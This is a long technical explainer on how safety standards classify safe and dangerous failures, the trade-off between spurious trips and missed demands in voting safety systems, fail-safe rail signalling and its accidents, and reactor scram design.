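Another case is a chip that fails dangerously if its ground pin loses contact. A sensible designer adds a second ground pin, so that both have to fail before the chip does. But losing either pin arguably "decreases the probability that the safety function operates correctly when required", which is the standard's wording for a dangerous failure. The chip's dangerous failure rate therefore depends on how the engineer reads that definition. Suppose each pin fails 10 times per billion hours. On the strict reading, the loss of either pin counts, so the second pin raises the rate from 10 to 20 and the SFF gets worse. An engineer who treats the pins as backups for each other would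 count only failures that affect both at once. If those make up 10 per cent, a typical assumption, the rate falls to 1.

A small sensor bias is harder to classify. Analog Devices describes a toxic gas sensor with a stated accuracy of plus or minus 2 percentage points, used where a concentration above 10 per cent can kill. An electronic fault that makes it read 1 point too low could count as dangerous, because the alarm is slightly less likely to sound in time. It could also count as having no effect, because the reading is still within the stated accuracy. If the sensor read 1 point too high, the alarm would be more likely to sound, and the fault could count as safe. Guidance for the car standard ISO 26262 suggests, more naturally, that some deviations are errors that have not yet become failures.

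The wording also conflicts with the standard's own definition of failure as the termination of an ability. A fault that only makes the loss of that ability more likely does not meet this definition, yet it can be a "dangerous failure". ISO/TR 12489 deals with this by adding the word "critical" when a failure completely blocks the safety action or triggers it. In a system that acts when two of its three sensors agree, the first sensor to give a false alarm has a safe failure, while the second has a critical safe failure because it trips the system.

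Analog Devices would remove the wording about probability from both definitions, or at least explain its purpose. It would also calculate the SFF using only failures that can disable the safety function by themselves, and leave combinations of failures to the probability calculation. This seems reasonable because the second ground pin would no longer make a safer chip look worse. Always choosing the least favourable class would be simpler and more cautious, but Analog Devices warns that it could make safety equipment so expensive that fewer people use it.

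### The third edition

The 2010 edition is still in force. Voting on the third edition of Part 2, which contains the hardware requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, but the document is still in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The SFF will probably remain in the standard. The draft that national committees received in February 2025, IEC (2025), keeps both the annex on calculating it and the tables that link it to integrity levels. The draft also adds requirements for diagnostic functions, which could help settle how engineers should treat a failed self-test. The accompanying draft of Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for diagnostic functions and artificial intelligence. Its list of significant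 changes includes "various clarifications" to definitions but does not name the safe and dangerous failure classes.

### How other schemes classify the same failure

PDS uses almost the same terms as IEC 61508 but groups the failure classes differently. In PDS, a failure is critical if it affects either of the safety system's two functions, which are to act on a demand and not to act without one. Safe failures are therefore also critical in PDS.

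The offshore database OREDA and the related oil and gas standard ISO 14224 do not separate safe from dangerous failures at all. They rank failures by how much of the equipment's performance is lost:

- A critical failure immediately ends the equipment's ability to perform a required function.
- A degraded failure reduces performance but leaves the essential functions working.
- An incipient failure is an early symptom that is barely noticeable.

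The critical class usually includes DD, DU and SU failures because keeping up production is one of the required functions. The table compares how the schemes classify three things that can go wrong with a shutdown valve.

| Event | IEC 61508 (1998) | IEC 61508 (2010) | PDS | OREDA and ISO 14224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will not close | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous, critical | Critical |
| Closes without a signal | Safe | Safe | Safe, critical | Critical |
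| Loses a little hydraulic oil but works normally | Safe | No effect | Non-critical | Incipient |

ISO 26262 is closer to the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 because it lacks a "no effect" class, and engineers in the car industry typically count such failures as safe. A manufacturer that sells the same chip for cars and for factory equipment may therefore have to classify a fault as safe for the car customer but not for the factory customer. The chip's documentation has to identify the standard used, or one of these customers will misread the failure rates.

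The differences also matter when engineers take failure rates from a database. Suppose a plant's records list ten valve failures as critical under the OREDA scheme. In six of them the valve would not close, and in the other four it closed without a signal. Under IEC 61508, the first six are dangerous and the other four are safe. An analyst who assumed that "critical" meant "dangerous" would overestimate the dangerous failure rate by two thirds.

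## Unneeded shutdowns and the trade-off with missed ones

IEC 61508 classifies a valve that closes without a signal as a safe failure, but the plant still stops, and its owner will want to know how often to expect this. Designers can reduce unneeded stops by requiring two sensors to agree before the system acts, but they then have to check how many real emergencies the system will miss.

### Why safety systems trip without a demand

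Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a spurious trip of the safety function from a spurious shutdown of the process, which the trip usually but not always causes. In *Solutions for problems*, Rausand and Lundteigen (2017) give the example of sensors that only raise an alarm, which leaves the operators free to do something other than shut down the process.

Lundteigen and Rausand estimate how often a system will trip by adding the rates of component failures, false demands and detected dangerous faults that force a stop.

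Component failures include a hydraulic leak that closes a valve and a calibration error that makes a pressure sensor read too high. Poor design, installation and maintenance make such failures more likely. The loss of a shared supply, such as electricity, can trip several components at once.

A false demand, such as a welder's torch near a flame detector, can shut down a healthy system. Requiring two detectors to agree does not help if both detect the torch. Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the rate of false demands by the probability that the system is able to respond, because a hidden dangerous fault prevents it from responding to false demands as well as real ones. A detector that no longer reacts to welding may therefore have stopped working.

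Detected faults force a stop when too few healthy parts remain. Suppose a pipeline has four pressure sensors, and two of them must report high pressure before the valves close. A healthy sensor sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so the diagnostics can detect a fault when the current is outside that range. If they find dangerous faults in three sensors, the fourth cannot close the valves alone, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it reasonable for the logic solver to shut the plant down. The shutdown counts as spurious because the pressure was normal, but it seems harsh to call it unneeded when the pipeline had lost its protection.

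The plant could also keep running during the repair. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 lets users do this if they raise an alarm, repair the fault promptly and protect the process by other means in the meantime. The IADC Lexicon defines a compromise, the maximum permitted repair time. If this is 8 hours, for example, staff shut the process down when the repair takes longer.

Running a plant without protection can be very risky. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, consider a pair of components, either of which can stop the process. Each has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, staff test both once a year, and a repair takes a month. Hidden failures alone give the pair a probability of about 0.000026 of failing to act when needed. If staff disconnect both components during every repair while the plant keeps running, the probability rises to about 0.0015, nearly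 60 times as high. Stopping the plant for the repair avoids this increase.

### Voting

Engineers call the parallel parts of a safety system channels, and they combine the channels' signals using a rule called voting. A k-out-of-n group triggers a stop when at least k of its n channels signal for one. For example, a 2-out-of-3 group of pressure sensors shuts down the plant when any two read high pressure.

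The group can respond to a real demand as long as k channels still work, so it tolerates n − k dangerous failures. It trips by mistake once k channels give a false signal, so it tolerates k − 1 false signals.

| Group | Dangerous failures tolerated | False signals tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-out-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
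| 2-out-of-4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-out-of-4 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers of false signals and dangerous failures that a voting group of n channels can tolerate always add up to n − 1. With a fixed number of channels, tolerating one more false signal means tolerating one fewer dangerous failure. A group needs at least three channels to tolerate one of each, which helps explain why 2-out-of-3 voting is popular.

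The layout of the pipes can also create a voting group. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes two shutdown valves in series on a gas pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so they form a 1-out-of-2 group, but the second valve also adds another way for the plant to stop by accident.

Ye recommends drawing a separate reliability diagram for each of these duties. If it takes k of a group's n channels to stop the process, at least n − k + 1 must not trip for the process to keep running, which means three channels in a 2-out-of-4 group. Ye found that the 2-out-of-4 formula in a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA) got this wrong. The oil company Saudi Aramco took its own formulas from the same report.

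### Trips and missed demands compared

Suppose each channel gives false stop signals at a rate (λ) of 2 per million hours. In 5 per cent of cases (the share β), a common cause such as a calibration mistake affects every channel at once. Staff take 8 hours on average to repair a channel (the mean time to repair, or MTTR).

With one channel, every false signal trips the plant:

λ × 8,760 = 0.000002 × 8,760 ≈ 0.018 trips a year

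That is one trip every 57 years.

In a 1-out-of-2 group, either channel can trip the plant. The two channels fail separately at a combined rate of 2(1 − β)λ, and common causes add βλ. The total is (2 − β)λ:

1.95 × 0.000002 × 8,760 ≈ 0.034 trips a year

Ye uses the simpler 2λ, which gives 0.035. Lundteigen and Rausand also prefer it, because they find it odd that common causes should lower the trip rate. But a slightly lower rate makes sense, because two channels that fail together stop the plant once instead of the two times they would if they failed months apart.

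A 2-out-of-3 group trips only if two channels give false signals at the same time. Any of the three can fail first, at a combined rate of 3(1 − β)λ. One of the other two must then fail before staff have repaired the first, and the probability of this is about 2(1 − β)λ × MTTR, or 0.00003. Multiplying the two expressions and adding the common causes gives:

6[(1 − β)λ]² × MTTR + βλ ≈ 0.17 + 100 ≈ 100 trips per billion hours

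This is about 0.0009 trips a year, or one every 1,140 years.

The probability of failure on demand depends on a different kind of failure. Suppose each channel also has 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, again with a 5 per cent common-cause share, and staff test all the channels together once a year. Here λ stands for the rate of these hidden failures and τ for the 8,760 hours between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas for the average probability are:

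- 1-out-of-1: λτ ÷ 2
- 1-out-of-2: [(1 − β)λτ]² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2
- 2-out-of-3: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ ÷ 2

The formulas assume identical channels, constant failure rates, and tests that find every fault and leave the channel as good as new. They also leave out the time for testing and repair. The table gives the results, along with those for a 2-out-of-2 group calculated the same way.

| Group | Spurious trips a year | Average time between trips | Probability of failure on demand | Real demands missed |
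|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 0.018 | 57 years | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.034 | 29 years | 0.0005 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.0009 | 1,140 years | 0.017 | 1 in 59 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.0009 | 1,140 years | 0.0007 | 1 in 1,400 |

Compared with a single channel, a 1-out-of-2 group makes missed demands about 17 times rarer but nearly doubles the number of spurious trips. A 2-out-of-2 group uses the same equipment but makes spurious trips 20 times rarer and nearly doubles the number of missed demands. A 2-out-of-3 group has far fewer of both than a single channel, but it needs a third channel and still misses about a third more demands than the 1-out-of-2 group.

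Sources differ in what they count as a trip, which affects comparisons between these results and published figures. Lundteigen and Rausand report that the Norwegian PDS method uses "spurious trip" for a single component as well as for a whole safety function. ISA's technical report uses it for an unintended shutdown of the process. In the 2-out-of-3 group, at least one channel gives a false signal about 0.05 times a year, nearly 60 times as often as the group trips.

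### How reliable the estimates are

Common causes account for 99.8 per cent of the trips in the 2-out-of-3 group, so the trip rate depends almost entirely on the assumption that 5 per cent of failures have a common cause. If the true share were 10 per cent, the group would trip twice as often.

That share is hard to estimate. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit spurious ones, which can have different causes. For instance, debris can jam a valve open, but a hydraulic fluid leak is more likely to close it. The estimated trip rate also depends on the method used. PDS doubles the common-cause term for a 2-out-of-3 group, which would raise the estimate to about 0.0018 trips a year.

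Researchers are still revising the formulas. Jigar and colleagues developed new ones in 2016 because of weaknesses in those already in use. In *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (2020), Qi, Kan and colleagues proposed formulas for any k-out-of-n group.

The 8-hour repair time also assumes that someone notices the false signal. If it went unnoticed for six months, coincidences between separate failures would cause almost as many trips as common causes do. Ye believes diagnostics, routine inspections or the trip itself reveal most of these failures. Dangerous failures can stay hidden until the yearly test, so coincidences matter much more for missed demands. They account for 39 per cent of the 2-out-of-3 group's probability of failure on demand.

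More frequent testing is one way to reduce missed shutdowns without causing more unneeded ones. Testing a single channel every six months instead of every year would halve its probability of missing a demand, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that the test interval does not affect the trip rate.

### Trips in a complete system

Voting between sensors may do little to reduce unneeded shutdowns of the whole system. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the trip rate of a pipeline protection system with a 2-out-of-4 group of pressure sensors, one logic solver and two valves in a 1-out-of-2 group. They use assumed failure rates and include detected dangerous faults that force a stop.

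| Part of the system | Spurious trips per million hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Four pressure sensors | 0.35 | 1% |
| Logic solver | 6.1 | 23% |
| Two valves | 20.3 | 76% |
| Whole system | 26.8 | 100% |

The system would trip about once every four years. Better sensors would hardly change this, since three quarters of the trips come from valves closing by themselves. Nearly all the trips caused by the logic solver come from detected dangerous faults.

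The valves are hard to improve by voting. If both had to close to stop the flow, spurious closures would seldom stop production, but Rausand and Lundteigen expect the system would then miss its required safety integrity level. A 2-out-of-3 arrangement of valves would be too expensive and complex. They recommend choosing a valve with low rates of both safe and dangerous failures. They also note that the requirements on safe failure fraction may lead the designer to choose a valve that is more likely to fail closed.

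Whether one trip every four years is acceptable depends on the plant. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate that a company with five such systems on the seabed would need to plan a repair operation almost every year because of the valves alone.

A plant cannot easily check the estimate against its own records. If trips occur at random at the calculated rate, the plant has a 31 per cent chance of having none in five years. A company with many similar systems would learn more by combining their records.

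### How a false stop can cause harm

A spurious trip normally leaves the plant in its safe state, but Signoret and Collas (2016) argue in *ISO/TR 12489 Executive summary* that it can be a safety problem as well as a production problem. Both have led the project behind this oil and gas report. They point out that pressure in oil and gas equipment can rise after a shutdown and that accidents often occur during restarts. Ye adds that investigating a trip and restarting the process give staff more opportunities to make mistakes. Stopping and starting also puts extra stress on the equipment.

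The danger of restarting can change which design is safer. Suppose real demands arise once every ten years. Over a million years of operation, the 2-out-of-3 group in the earlier example would miss about 18 more demands than the 1-out-of-2 group but cause about 33,000 fewer restarts. If more than about one restart in 1,800 led to an accident as serious as a missed demand, the 2-out-of-3 group would be safer overall.

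Some safety actions are dangerous at the wrong moment. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, which could cause a crash. They also cite the outlet valve of a production separator, a vessel that separates the oil, gas and water coming from a well. If the valve closes by mistake while the well keeps flowing, the vessel can overfill or its pressure can rise.

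A blowout preventer sits on top of an oil well during drilling and can seal it by cutting through whatever is inside. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that, even when a crew is losing control of a well, it may be better to move the pipes or tools out of the way before closing the preventer. A preventer that closed automatically whenever the power failed could make the situation worse. Designers may therefore make it need power to close, so that a power cut cannot trigger it, but then the crew cannot close it if they need to during a power cut.

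Frequent false trips also make operators trust a safety system less, and Ye warns that they may bypass it temporarily or permanently. CEN's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2016), the European edition of ISO/TR 12489, cites a safety system "disconnected because of too many spurious trips" as an example of a dangerous situation.

Even a short bypass can cancel the benefit of a second channel. If operators disconnect the 1-out-of-2 group for 88 hours a year, or 1 per cent of the time, its probability of missing a demand rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0105. That is higher than the 0.0088 for a single channel that nobody bypasses.

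### What the standards require

The 2017 text of IEC 61511, as quoted by Ye, requires the specification of each safety function to include a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate". Lundteigen and Rausand add that designers must estimate the spurious trip rate and consider it when choosing a design, although the standard does not explain how. Neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 provides a formula. According to Ye, safety engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on safety integrity level calculations.

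The guidance for the 2003 edition was looser. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), which reproduces it, calls for a figure only "if there is a target frequency for nuisance trips". It also lets designers choose whether a faulty sensor should signal a trip or a normal reading. If a faulty sensor gives a normal reading, the process avoids an unneeded stop, but the operator then needs an alarm and the training to get the sensor repaired. After a trip, the process should normally restart only when an operator acts.

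The guidance also recommends checking periodically whether components fail as often as the designers assumed. If they fail more often, the design may have to change.

The original 2013 edition of ISO/TR 12489, *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries*, is still current. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It calls for a high probability that the safety system will act when needed and a low frequency of spurious actions. Lundteigen and Rausand note that it also calls for an analysis to confirm the balance. Ideally, according to CEN, the same engineers would work on both. In practice, companies usually give safety and production to different departments, and the international standards encourage this split because none of them covers both safety and dependability.

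## Rail signalling, where stopping is the safe outcome

A process plant has to weigh unneeded shutdowns against missed ones, whereas railway signalling is mostly designed to favour stopping. A train may proceed only if the equipment has positive evidence that the line ahead is clear, and otherwise it has to stop. This suits railways because a train cannot steer around an obstacle, and a fast one often cannot brake within the distance its driver can see. As a result, many trains wait at red signals because of a fault rather than another train.

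### How a track circuit works

Most of that evidence traditionally comes from the track circuit, which William Robinson invented and a railway first used in 1872. *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix to a 1976 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains the simplest version. Engineers divide the line into sections called blocks and insulate each block's rails from those of the next. A battery connects to the two rails at one end of the block, and a relay (an electrically operated switch) connects to them at the other.

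1. When the block is empty, current flows along one rail, through the relay's coil and back along the other rail. The coil becomes a magnet and lifts a metal arm called the armature, which switches on the green light.
2. When a train enters, its wheels and axles join the two rails. Most of the current takes this easier path, and too little reaches the coil.
3. The armature drops, switching off the green light and switching on the red one.
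4. When the train leaves, the current returns to the coil and lifts the armature again.

A broken wire or a flat battery also cuts off the current, so the armature drops just as it would for a train. If the lamps lose power too, the signal goes dark, and drivers must treat a dark signal as red. Engineers call this de-energise-to-stop design, because the system needs energy only to let a train go. The gas valve that hydraulic pressure holds open works on the same principle.

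The safe outcome depends on the relay's armature dropping. Designers use gravity to pull it down, since a spring can break. They also make at least one of each pair of green-light contacts from carbon or a carbon and silver mix, which cannot weld shut. *Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a technical report from the International Union of Railways (UIC), classes a relay as "type N" if engineers can trust it to drop without a check, and as "type C" if another circuit must confirm that it has dropped.

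UIC also calculates how often a simple circuit of this kind fails if it operates 100 times a day. The table shows the results scaled up to a railway with 10,000 such circuits.

| Failure | Type C relay, without a check | Type N relay |
|---|---|---|
| Relay drops when it should not | 5 times a year | 5 times a year |
| Relay fails to drop when it should | 0.7 times a year | Once in about 270 years |

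With type N relays, needless stops outnumber undetected trains by about 1,400 to 1. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the failure rates come from laboratory tests of type C relays about 40 years before the report, and UIC thinks the relays now perform perhaps ten times better in service. UIC also assumes that type N relays never stick. The calculation covers the relay, one contact and the wiring, but not the rails or the train's wheels.

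### How a stray current can defeat it

Even with a type N relay, there is still a small chance that a train goes undetected. UIC calculates that half of this chance comes from wires touching each other and half from a stray voltage reaching the relay. De-energise-to-stop design protects against a loss of energy, but not against energy from an unintended source.

Suppose a relay needs 100 milliamps to lift its armature and 60 to hold it up. A train enters the block and cuts the current from the battery to 10 milliamps, which should make the armature drop. If a stray current adds 55 milliamps, the coil still gets 65, which is too little to lift the armature but enough to hold it up. The signal behind the train then stays green.

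The current that drives electric trains often returns through the same rails, which makes it an obvious source of stray current. Railways that run on direct current therefore detect trains with alternating current instead of the simple battery circuit. UIC describes one type of relay that responds only to frequencies within 2 hertz of the one it is built for.

One of Britain's worst modern rail accidents happened near Clapham Junction in London in December 1988. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Summary of learning* (2023) describes how workers on a resignalling project left an old wire loose and uninsulated. The wire touched other circuitry, and a signal that should have been red allowed a train to proceed. It ran into the train in front, and 35 people died.

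The circuit can also miss a train even when there is no stray current. According to Rail Engineer's *Train detection*, a light film of rust on the rails or wheels can stop the train from connecting the two rails properly. In wet weather, water lets current leak between the rails, so a technician may turn up the supply to keep the relay working. If nobody tests the circuit again after the track dries, the relay may get enough current to stay up under a train.

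Even a power cut, the standard example of a safe failure, can be dangerous when the power returns. UIC notes that a short interruption makes a block appear occupied and then clear, as if a train had passed. The signalling system could then release points that a real train still needs. Engineers therefore monitor the power supply and prevent the release after an interruption.

### Three routes to fail-safety

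A relay can rely on gravity to fail safely, but a transistor can fail either on or off, so electronic signalling needs other methods. The European standard for such equipment is EN 50129, part of the railway counterpart of IEC 61508. The 2024 draft of *EN 50129:2026* (2026), from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, defines fail-safe as able to "enter or remain in a safe state" after a failure, and a safe state as a "condition which continues to preserve safety".

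Microchip's *System Design Approach*, a chipmaker's guide, summarises the standard's three routes:

- **Inherent fail-safety:** one item performs the function, and none of its credible failures is dangerous. The gravity relay is a good example. Microchip's own examples include a transformer that isolates two circuits, since its insulation depends on the material and the distance between the coils.
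- **Composite fail-safety:** at least two independent items perform the function, and the system gives permission only if they agree. For example, two computers may both have to conclude that a signal can turn green.
- **Reactive fail-safety:** one item performs the function while another watches it and forces a safe state if it detects a dangerous fault. For example, a simple computer might monitor the powerful one that controls the signals, and cut its output.

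The composite approach is a form of voting in which either computer can stop the train, so a faulty computer causes needless stops but cannot clear the signal on its own.

With the reactive route, the signal can be wrongly green until the second computer responds. If that takes half a second, a train at 144 km/h covers 20 metres, and the designer has to show that this is harmless.

Both routes also need the two items to be independent, which is easy to get wrong in software. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer sends speed limits to trains by radio. In October 2017 it restarted automatically and failed to load the temporary limits. Staff had a display that could have revealed the problem, but it showed the limits as if they were in force. RAIB found that a single fault had affected both the loading and the display. Four trains ran without the temporary limits, and one approached a level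 crossing much too fast to give people there enough warning.

A new edition of EN 50129 came out in May 2026. It replaces the 2018 edition, and countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, according to the British version, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026). The main changes concern cybersecurity, software and other tools, qualification tests, insulation and the requirements for the least critical functions. The annex on managing faults is not on the list, so the three routes have probably not changed much. They date back at least to CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2009), a guide to an earlier edition.

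### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Railway engineers had their own names for safe and dangerous failures long before IEC 61508. A *right-side failure* is a failure of signalling equipment that "cannot result in any hazard to the safety of railway traffic" (Electropedia, 2017). A *wrong-side failure* is one that results in a "less restrictive condition for the movement of traffic than is appropriate" (Electropedia, 2017).

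| What goes wrong | What the driver sees | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|
| A track circuit wire breaks | Red signal | Right-side |
| The green lamp burns out | Dark signal, which means stop | Right-side |
| Rust keeps a train from joining the rails | Green signal behind the train | Wrong-side |
| A loose wire powers a relay | Green signal | Wrong-side |
| Speed limits are missing after a restart | Permission to go too fast | Wrong-side |

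The two definitions differ slightly. The second compares the signal with what it should have shown, which an investigator can usually establish. The first requires that no hazard could follow, which is much harder to prove. If a false red signal makes staff move trains by hand and one of them makes a mistake, the signal failure has contributed to a hazard. Read strictly, the first definition would then exclude this failure, although signalling engineers would still call it right-side.

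A broken rail is also hard to classify. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, lists it as a possible cause of track circuit failure in *Track circuits explained* (2019). But trains should not run over a broken rail, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track circuit requirements*, a US rule, generally requires the relay to drop when a rail breaks. The red signal is a correct response to a real danger, so a railway that records it as an equipment failure is misclassifying it.

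### What the authorities count

The EU's rail safety directive of 2016 requires member states to report certain precursors of accidents, whether or not an accident follows:

- broken rails
- buckled or misaligned track
- wrong-side signalling failures
- signals passed at danger (at red) where the train goes on to reach a danger point
- signals passed at danger where it does not
- broken wheels
- broken axles

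The list has no entry for right-side failures. A signal that turns red for no reason, for example, appears in the figures for delays instead. *Wrong side signaling failure*, a glossary entry from Spain's statistics office (INE), gives the directive's definition of a wrong-side failure, which is a failure in the infrastructure or on the train that results in information less restrictive than the situation demands.

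This is a sensible way to look for warnings of another accident like Clapham, but it leaves out failures that turn signals red. A railway whose track circuits failed to red twice as often as the year before would report no change in its signalling precursors, even though its staff had to move twice as many trains by hand.

Wrong-side failures are counted only if somebody notices them, and *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, warns that some may go unrecorded. In many signal boxes, the only sign that a track circuit has missed a train is a light on a panel, and the signaller has to be looking at the right part of the panel at the right moment. A false red signal is much harder to miss because it stops a train. Newer systems raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected order, so an upgrade could increase the number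 of recorded failures even as the railway gets safer.

RAIB's figures are small but easier to interpret. By May 2023 it had investigated six incidents in which people had misapplied the design or testing rules that Britain introduced after Clapham. One of them, at London Waterloo in 2017, again involved wiring that should have been removed. Testers had added it to get around a problem, and a passenger train ran into a stationary engineering train at low speed.

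In November 2025 the European Commission circulated draft rules on measuring railway safety, which it had not yet adopted or endorsed. The draft, *Annexes to Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), would require railway operators to describe their most important safety measures and any new threats that each one introduces, including threats that arise when the measure works normally. An operator could therefore list a rear-end collision as a threat that automatic braking creates.

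The draft also calls for a measure's expected effectiveness, calculated as successful interventions divided by the number of times the measure is triggered. Suppose automatic brakes are triggered 100 times, 90 by a real danger and 10 by a fault, and stop the train every time. The ratio is 100 per cent if needless stops count as successes and 90 per cent if they do not.

### Moving trains after a failure

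A train cannot wait at a false red signal indefinitely. Passengers grow impatient, and sometimes they are left without heat, light or drinking water. If they climb down onto the track, they may be hit by another train or touch an electrified rail. Railways therefore have manual procedures for moving trains when the equipment has failed; British engineers call this degraded working. The signaller typically checks that the line is clear and gives the driver permission to pass the red signal. Network Rail requires the train to run at reduced speed because something may be on the track.

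ORR accepts that failing to red is "safe in the short term" but considers degraded working inherently less reliable at controlling risk. During degraded working, people take over the job of keeping trains apart, and few engineering controls remain to catch their mistakes. Safety therefore depends on them following the procedure and communicating well.

The collision at Hockham Road, a level crossing near Thetford in eastern England, shows how switching off equipment as a precaution can contribute to an accident. The crossing had red and green lights to tell road users when it was safe to cross. Network Rail could not establish with the manufacturer how the software met the required safety integrity level, so it switched the lights off pending improvements. Users then had to telephone the signaller for permission to cross. In April 2016 a shift supervisor failed to notice an approaching train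 and let a tractor cross. The train hit the tractor and seriously injured its driver. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that switching off the lights was a factor in the accident.

Drivers can also undo a stop by themselves. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) automatically brakes a train that passes certain red signals. ORR describes "reset and go", in which a driver wrongly resets the equipment and continues without the signaller's authority. The latest version of TPWS makes this less likely.

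The number of right-side failures matters here because each one may lead to a manual movement. There are 1,400 needless stops for every missed train. Suppose that one missed train in 100 ends in a collision. False red signals would then cause more collisions than false green ones if more than one needless stop in 140,000 ended in a collision. UIC's figures are too rough to show whether this is true of a real railway, but right-side failures are clearly worth preventing. ORR favours sensors that predict when equipment is about to fail, so that staff can repair it first.

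ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling*, a newer version of the regulator's guidance, ranks wrong-side failures and overspeeding as the most significant signalling risks. This is reasonable, since one signal wrongly showing green can send several trains towards danger at line speed, whereas a train under manual control usually moves slowly.

### The Wenzhou collision

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, killing 40 people. The Chinese government's investigation, published that December, found that lightning had caused two separate failures in the same stretch of track, one that stopped the front train and another that kept the signal behind it green.

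Lightning blew a fuse in the equipment that sent the control computer at Wenzhou South station data on which blocks were occupied. A fail-safe computer would have treated a block as occupied once it stopped receiving data about it. This one kept using the last data it had received, from when the block was empty, so it continued to show the block as clear to following trains.

The lightning also damaged a track circuit in the block. When train D3115 arrived, it picked up an abnormal code from the rails, and its automatic protection system stopped it. Controllers knew about the track circuit problem and had told the driver to switch to on-sight running if this happened and continue at less than 20 km/h. The driver tried, but the abnormal code kept the train stationary for more than seven minutes.

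| Time | D3115, in front | D301, behind |
|---|---|---|
| 20:21:46 | Protection system stops the train | Waiting at Yongjia, the previous station |
| 20:24:25 | Still stopped | Leaves Yongjia with a green signal |
| 20:29:26 | Moves off on sight | Approaching at speed |
| 20:29:32 | Moving slowly | Driver gets a radio warning |
| 20:30:05 | Travelling at 16 km/h | Hits D3115 at 99 km/h |

The investigation blamed serious design flaws in the control equipment, poor checks before the railway ministry approved it, and the way staff handled the fault. Considered by itself, D3115's stop was a right-side failure, because the train braked when it received a signal it could not interpret. But a stopped train is safe only if the next train stops before reaching it. If D3115 had continued at normal speed, the false green signal behind it would probably have done no harm that evening.

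The lightning caused both failures, so they were far more likely to coincide than independent failures would have been.

### Fires in tunnels

A burning train in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving. On 18 November 1996 a lorry caught fire on a shuttle train travelling through the Channel Tunnel from France to England. The procedure at the time was to drive a burning train out of the tunnel, where firefighters could reach it. But a warning light in the cab indicated a fault that could have derailed the train, so the driver stopped. The fire soon cut the power supply, so the train could not move again, and smoke surrounded the coach carrying the lorry drivers. All 34 people on board escaped through the service tunnel.

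The driver had to respond at once to a possible derailment, which called for stopping, and a fire, for which the procedure was to keep going. Eurotunnel, which operates the tunnel, later changed its procedure for lorry shuttles to a controlled stop beside one of the passages to the service tunnel. That is a good safe state for a tunnel with a smoke-free refuge every few hundred metres, but many older tunnels have no such refuges.

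In November 2000, a fire started in a heater on a funicular train at Kaprun in Austria and burned through the hydraulic lines. The train was designed to stop automatically when it lost hydraulic pressure, just as a signal is designed to turn red when a wire breaks. It stopped inside a steep tunnel, leaving the passengers in the smoke, and 155 people died.

EU rules for new passenger trains now require some of them to keep working during a fire. The technical specification for locomotives and passenger rolling stock divides trains into two fire safety categories. Category A trains are for routes where the distance between places to fight a fire and evacuate is at most 5 km, and their brakes have to keep working for 4 minutes. Category B trains may use longer tunnels, with up to 20 km between such places, and both their brakes and their traction have to keep working for 15 minutes. The times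 match the distances at 80 km/h:

- Category A: 80 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.3 km
- Category B: 80 × 15 ÷ 60 = 20 km

In the terms used for the steer-by-wire car, a category B train must be fail-operational for 15 minutes and can be fail-safe after that. The specification treats the passenger alarm in a similar way. Once the train has left the platform, pulling the alarm alerts the driver, who has about ten seconds to override it before the brakes apply. A driver in a tunnel can therefore continue to a place where passengers can get out.

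## Nuclear reactors, where every unplanned shutdown is counted

Unlike a burning train, which may have to keep moving until it reaches a good place to stop, a nuclear reactor can shut down within seconds at any time. Its fuel keeps producing heat afterward, though, and can melt if nothing cools it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts each plant's unplanned rapid shutdowns, including those an operator correctly decides to make. In 2000 the industry warned that counting these might make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down.

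### From sensor to control rods

Inside a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons that split further atoms. The reactor is critical when this chain reaction sustains itself and subcritical when it dies away. A scram, or reactor trip, stops the reaction quickly, usually with control rods that absorb neutrons.

Suppose the coolant pressure falls too far in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type. A typical scram then goes like this:

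1. Four separate sensors measure the pressure.
2. Each sensor's channel compares its reading with a fixed limit, and signals for a trip once the pressure is below it.
3. When at least two of the four channels agree, the logic opens the trip breakers, which are large electrical switches.
4. The open breakers cut the power to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core.
5. The rods drop into the core under their own weight, usually within two or three seconds, and the chain reaction dies away.

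Operators can also open the breakers from the control room, which is called a manual scram. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. High-pressure water pushes them in, and the valves that release it open when they lose power.

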